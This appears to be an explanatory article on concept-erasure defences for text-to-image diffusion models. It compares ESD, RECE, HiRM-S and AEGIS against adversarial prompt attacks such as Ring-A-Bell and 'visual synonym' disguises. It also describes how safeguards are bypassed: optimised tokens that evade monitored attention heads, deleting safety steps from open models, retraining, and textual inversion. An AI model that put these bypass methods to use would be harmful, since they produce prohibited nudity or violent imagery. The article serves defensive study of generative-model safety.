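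ESD's 96% is far above the 35.79% in Ring-A-Bell's own test. This is probably partly because Huang and colleagues counted a picture as nudity if the detector found bare feet, armpits or a belly, while Hsu and colleagues counted only sexual body parts.

AdvUnlearn lowered the quality of ordinary pictures. FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 68.58 to 77.37. The pictures also matched their prompts less closely.

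*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a faster method, RECE. It starts with UCE's direct edit, then repeatedly calculates which encoded prompts would still bring the concept back and erases those too. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), RECE resisted Ring-A-Bell slightly better than the paper's own method but did more damage to other concepts.

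Several newer methods aim to reduce this damage. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested a new method, HiRM-S, against an attack in which the original model starts a picture and the model with the concept erased finishes it. The erased object or style was recognisable in 9.4% of cases with HiRM-S, compared with 21–37% for versions of ESD and 42.7% for UCE. HiRM-S still drew unrelated concepts correctly 81.1% of the time, compared with about 52% for two earlier methods designed to resist attacks.

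*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that erasure fails because it depends on particular prompts, and uses both images and text to define what the model should forget. *AEGIS* (February 2026), an erasure method unrelated to Huang and colleagues' defence of the same name, attributes the failure to the training target. It chooses a target based on adversarial prompts and adjusts the training to protect other concepts. Lu and colleagues found a general trade-off between avoiding side effects and resisting adversarial prompts, so a robustness score means little without a measure of what else the model has lost.

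### AEGIS and visual synonyms

Huang and colleagues' defence, published in July 2026, targets look-alike disguises, which they call visual synonym attacks. In their tests, these attacks produced nudity 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and still succeeded 80% of the time with ESD.

The researchers first looked for the point at which a harmless-looking prompt starts to become a harmful picture. They compared openly violent prompts (such as one for blood), look-alikes (spilled red paint) and harmless prompts (spilled blue paint). At each drawing step, they measured how similar the generator's internal activity was to its activity for one openly violent reference prompt, the anchor. Early on, activity for the look-alikes resembled activity for the harmless prompts, but midway through it moved towards that for the openly violent ones.

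The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention layer consists of many small units called heads, each of which brings in different information. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones using the heads' similarity to the anchor, and penalised it for using many heads, so it relied on the few most informative ones. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. For look-alike prompts, the relevant activity was concentrated in the deeper cross-attention layers.

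To check this, the researchers took the 100 strongest responses from the five most important heads. For violence, 96 of these came from unsafe prompts, compared with 19 for five randomly chosen heads. For nudity, the figures were 100 and 9. The researchers had found these heads using look-alikes, but the heads also responded to openly harmful prompts.

AEGIS changes the output of these heads while the generator draws. Let v be a head's output, a its output for the anchor, and â a vector of length 1 in the direction of a. The new output is

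v_new = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

The defence pushes the head's output away from the anchor. The constant α sets the strength of the push, and ‖v‖ scales it to the size of the output. The weight ω determines how much of the push applies. It is zero if the output doesn't resemble the anchor, which leaves the output unchanged, and rises to 1 as the similarity approaches the threshold β. A picture of ketchup should therefore get only a slight push, while a bloody scene gets the full push.

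The table shows the attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Prompts | Nudity, no defence | Nudity, AEGIS | Violence, no defence | Violence, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, undisguised | 45% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 9% | 49% | 3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Visual synonyms | 98% | 3% | 65% | 0% |

The best results against visual synonyms among the 16 other defences compared were 11% for nudity and 5% for violence. AEGIS hardly changed the quality of ordinary pictures (the nudity version had an FID of 68.99), but it increased the time per picture from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds. It also did best on harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones, such as chopped tomatoes and mannequins.

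The first column is hard to interpret because the definition of nudity is so broad that a picture of someone in a swimsuit could count as a successful attack. AEGIS's 3% rate under this definition means it also removed nearly all the bare feet and bellies, some of which a service might want to allow.

AEGIS may outperform the older methods largely because it was trained on visual synonyms and they were not. When the researchers gave ESD the same kind of examples, the success rate of visual synonyms against it fell from 80% to 0% for nudity and from 30% to 0% for violence. Its FID rose only slightly, to 70.45, but its pictures matched their prompts less well. This comparison needs checking because it contains at least one copying mistake. AdvUnlearn's rate for violence is given as 6.74%, which is impossible with 121 test prompts and identical to another method's result for nudity.

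The defence was also much weaker on FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different architecture. It only reduced the success rate of visual synonyms from 85.39% to 39.70% for nudity and from 57.85% to 26.28% for violence. The researchers had to identify the important heads again for this model. Autoregressive generators, such as OpenAI's, differ even more from the models in these tests. *EAR* (2025), which adapts erasure to such generators, notes that few methods exist for them and that erasing a single word is not enough.

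Finally, the researchers tested AEGIS against an attacker who knew how it worked and had full access to the model. The attack optimised a few tokens at the end of each prompt to avoid activating the monitored heads in the anchor's direction while staying close to the original prompt. It reduced the activation, but the share of unsafe pictures stayed near zero however the researchers balanced the two goals.

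This result is encouraging, but neither of the attack's goals directly rewarded a prohibited picture. An attack like UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for text that helps the protected model reconstruct such a picture, would have been a better test of whether the model could still be made to produce one.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these methods stops a user who has the model's weights and is willing to modify the model or its software. SLD and AEGIS are steps in the image-generation software, and a user can delete those steps. Erasure changes the weights, but a user can change them again.

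*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) brought back styles and objects that ESD and other methods had erased, without changing the generator. It used textual inversion, which learns the encoding of a new "word" for a concept from example pictures. That encoding need not match any sequence of ordinary words, so training the model to resist adversarial prompts may not block it.

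Retraining is a more direct way to restore a removed concept. Established methods can teach a diffusion model a new subject from a handful of pictures, and they work the same way for a subject that a developer has removed. They also work on a model trained only on filtered data. Such a model might need more examples because it has less knowledge to recover, but its owner cannot stop the training. A user can also skip retraining and download an older model that never had the protection.

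If a company keeps its generator on its own servers, users can't delete a safeguard, retrain the weights or insert an encoding directly. They can still send prompts developed on a public text encoder with methods such as Ring-A-Bell and JPA, so the company needs its prompt filter and image checker as well as concept removal.
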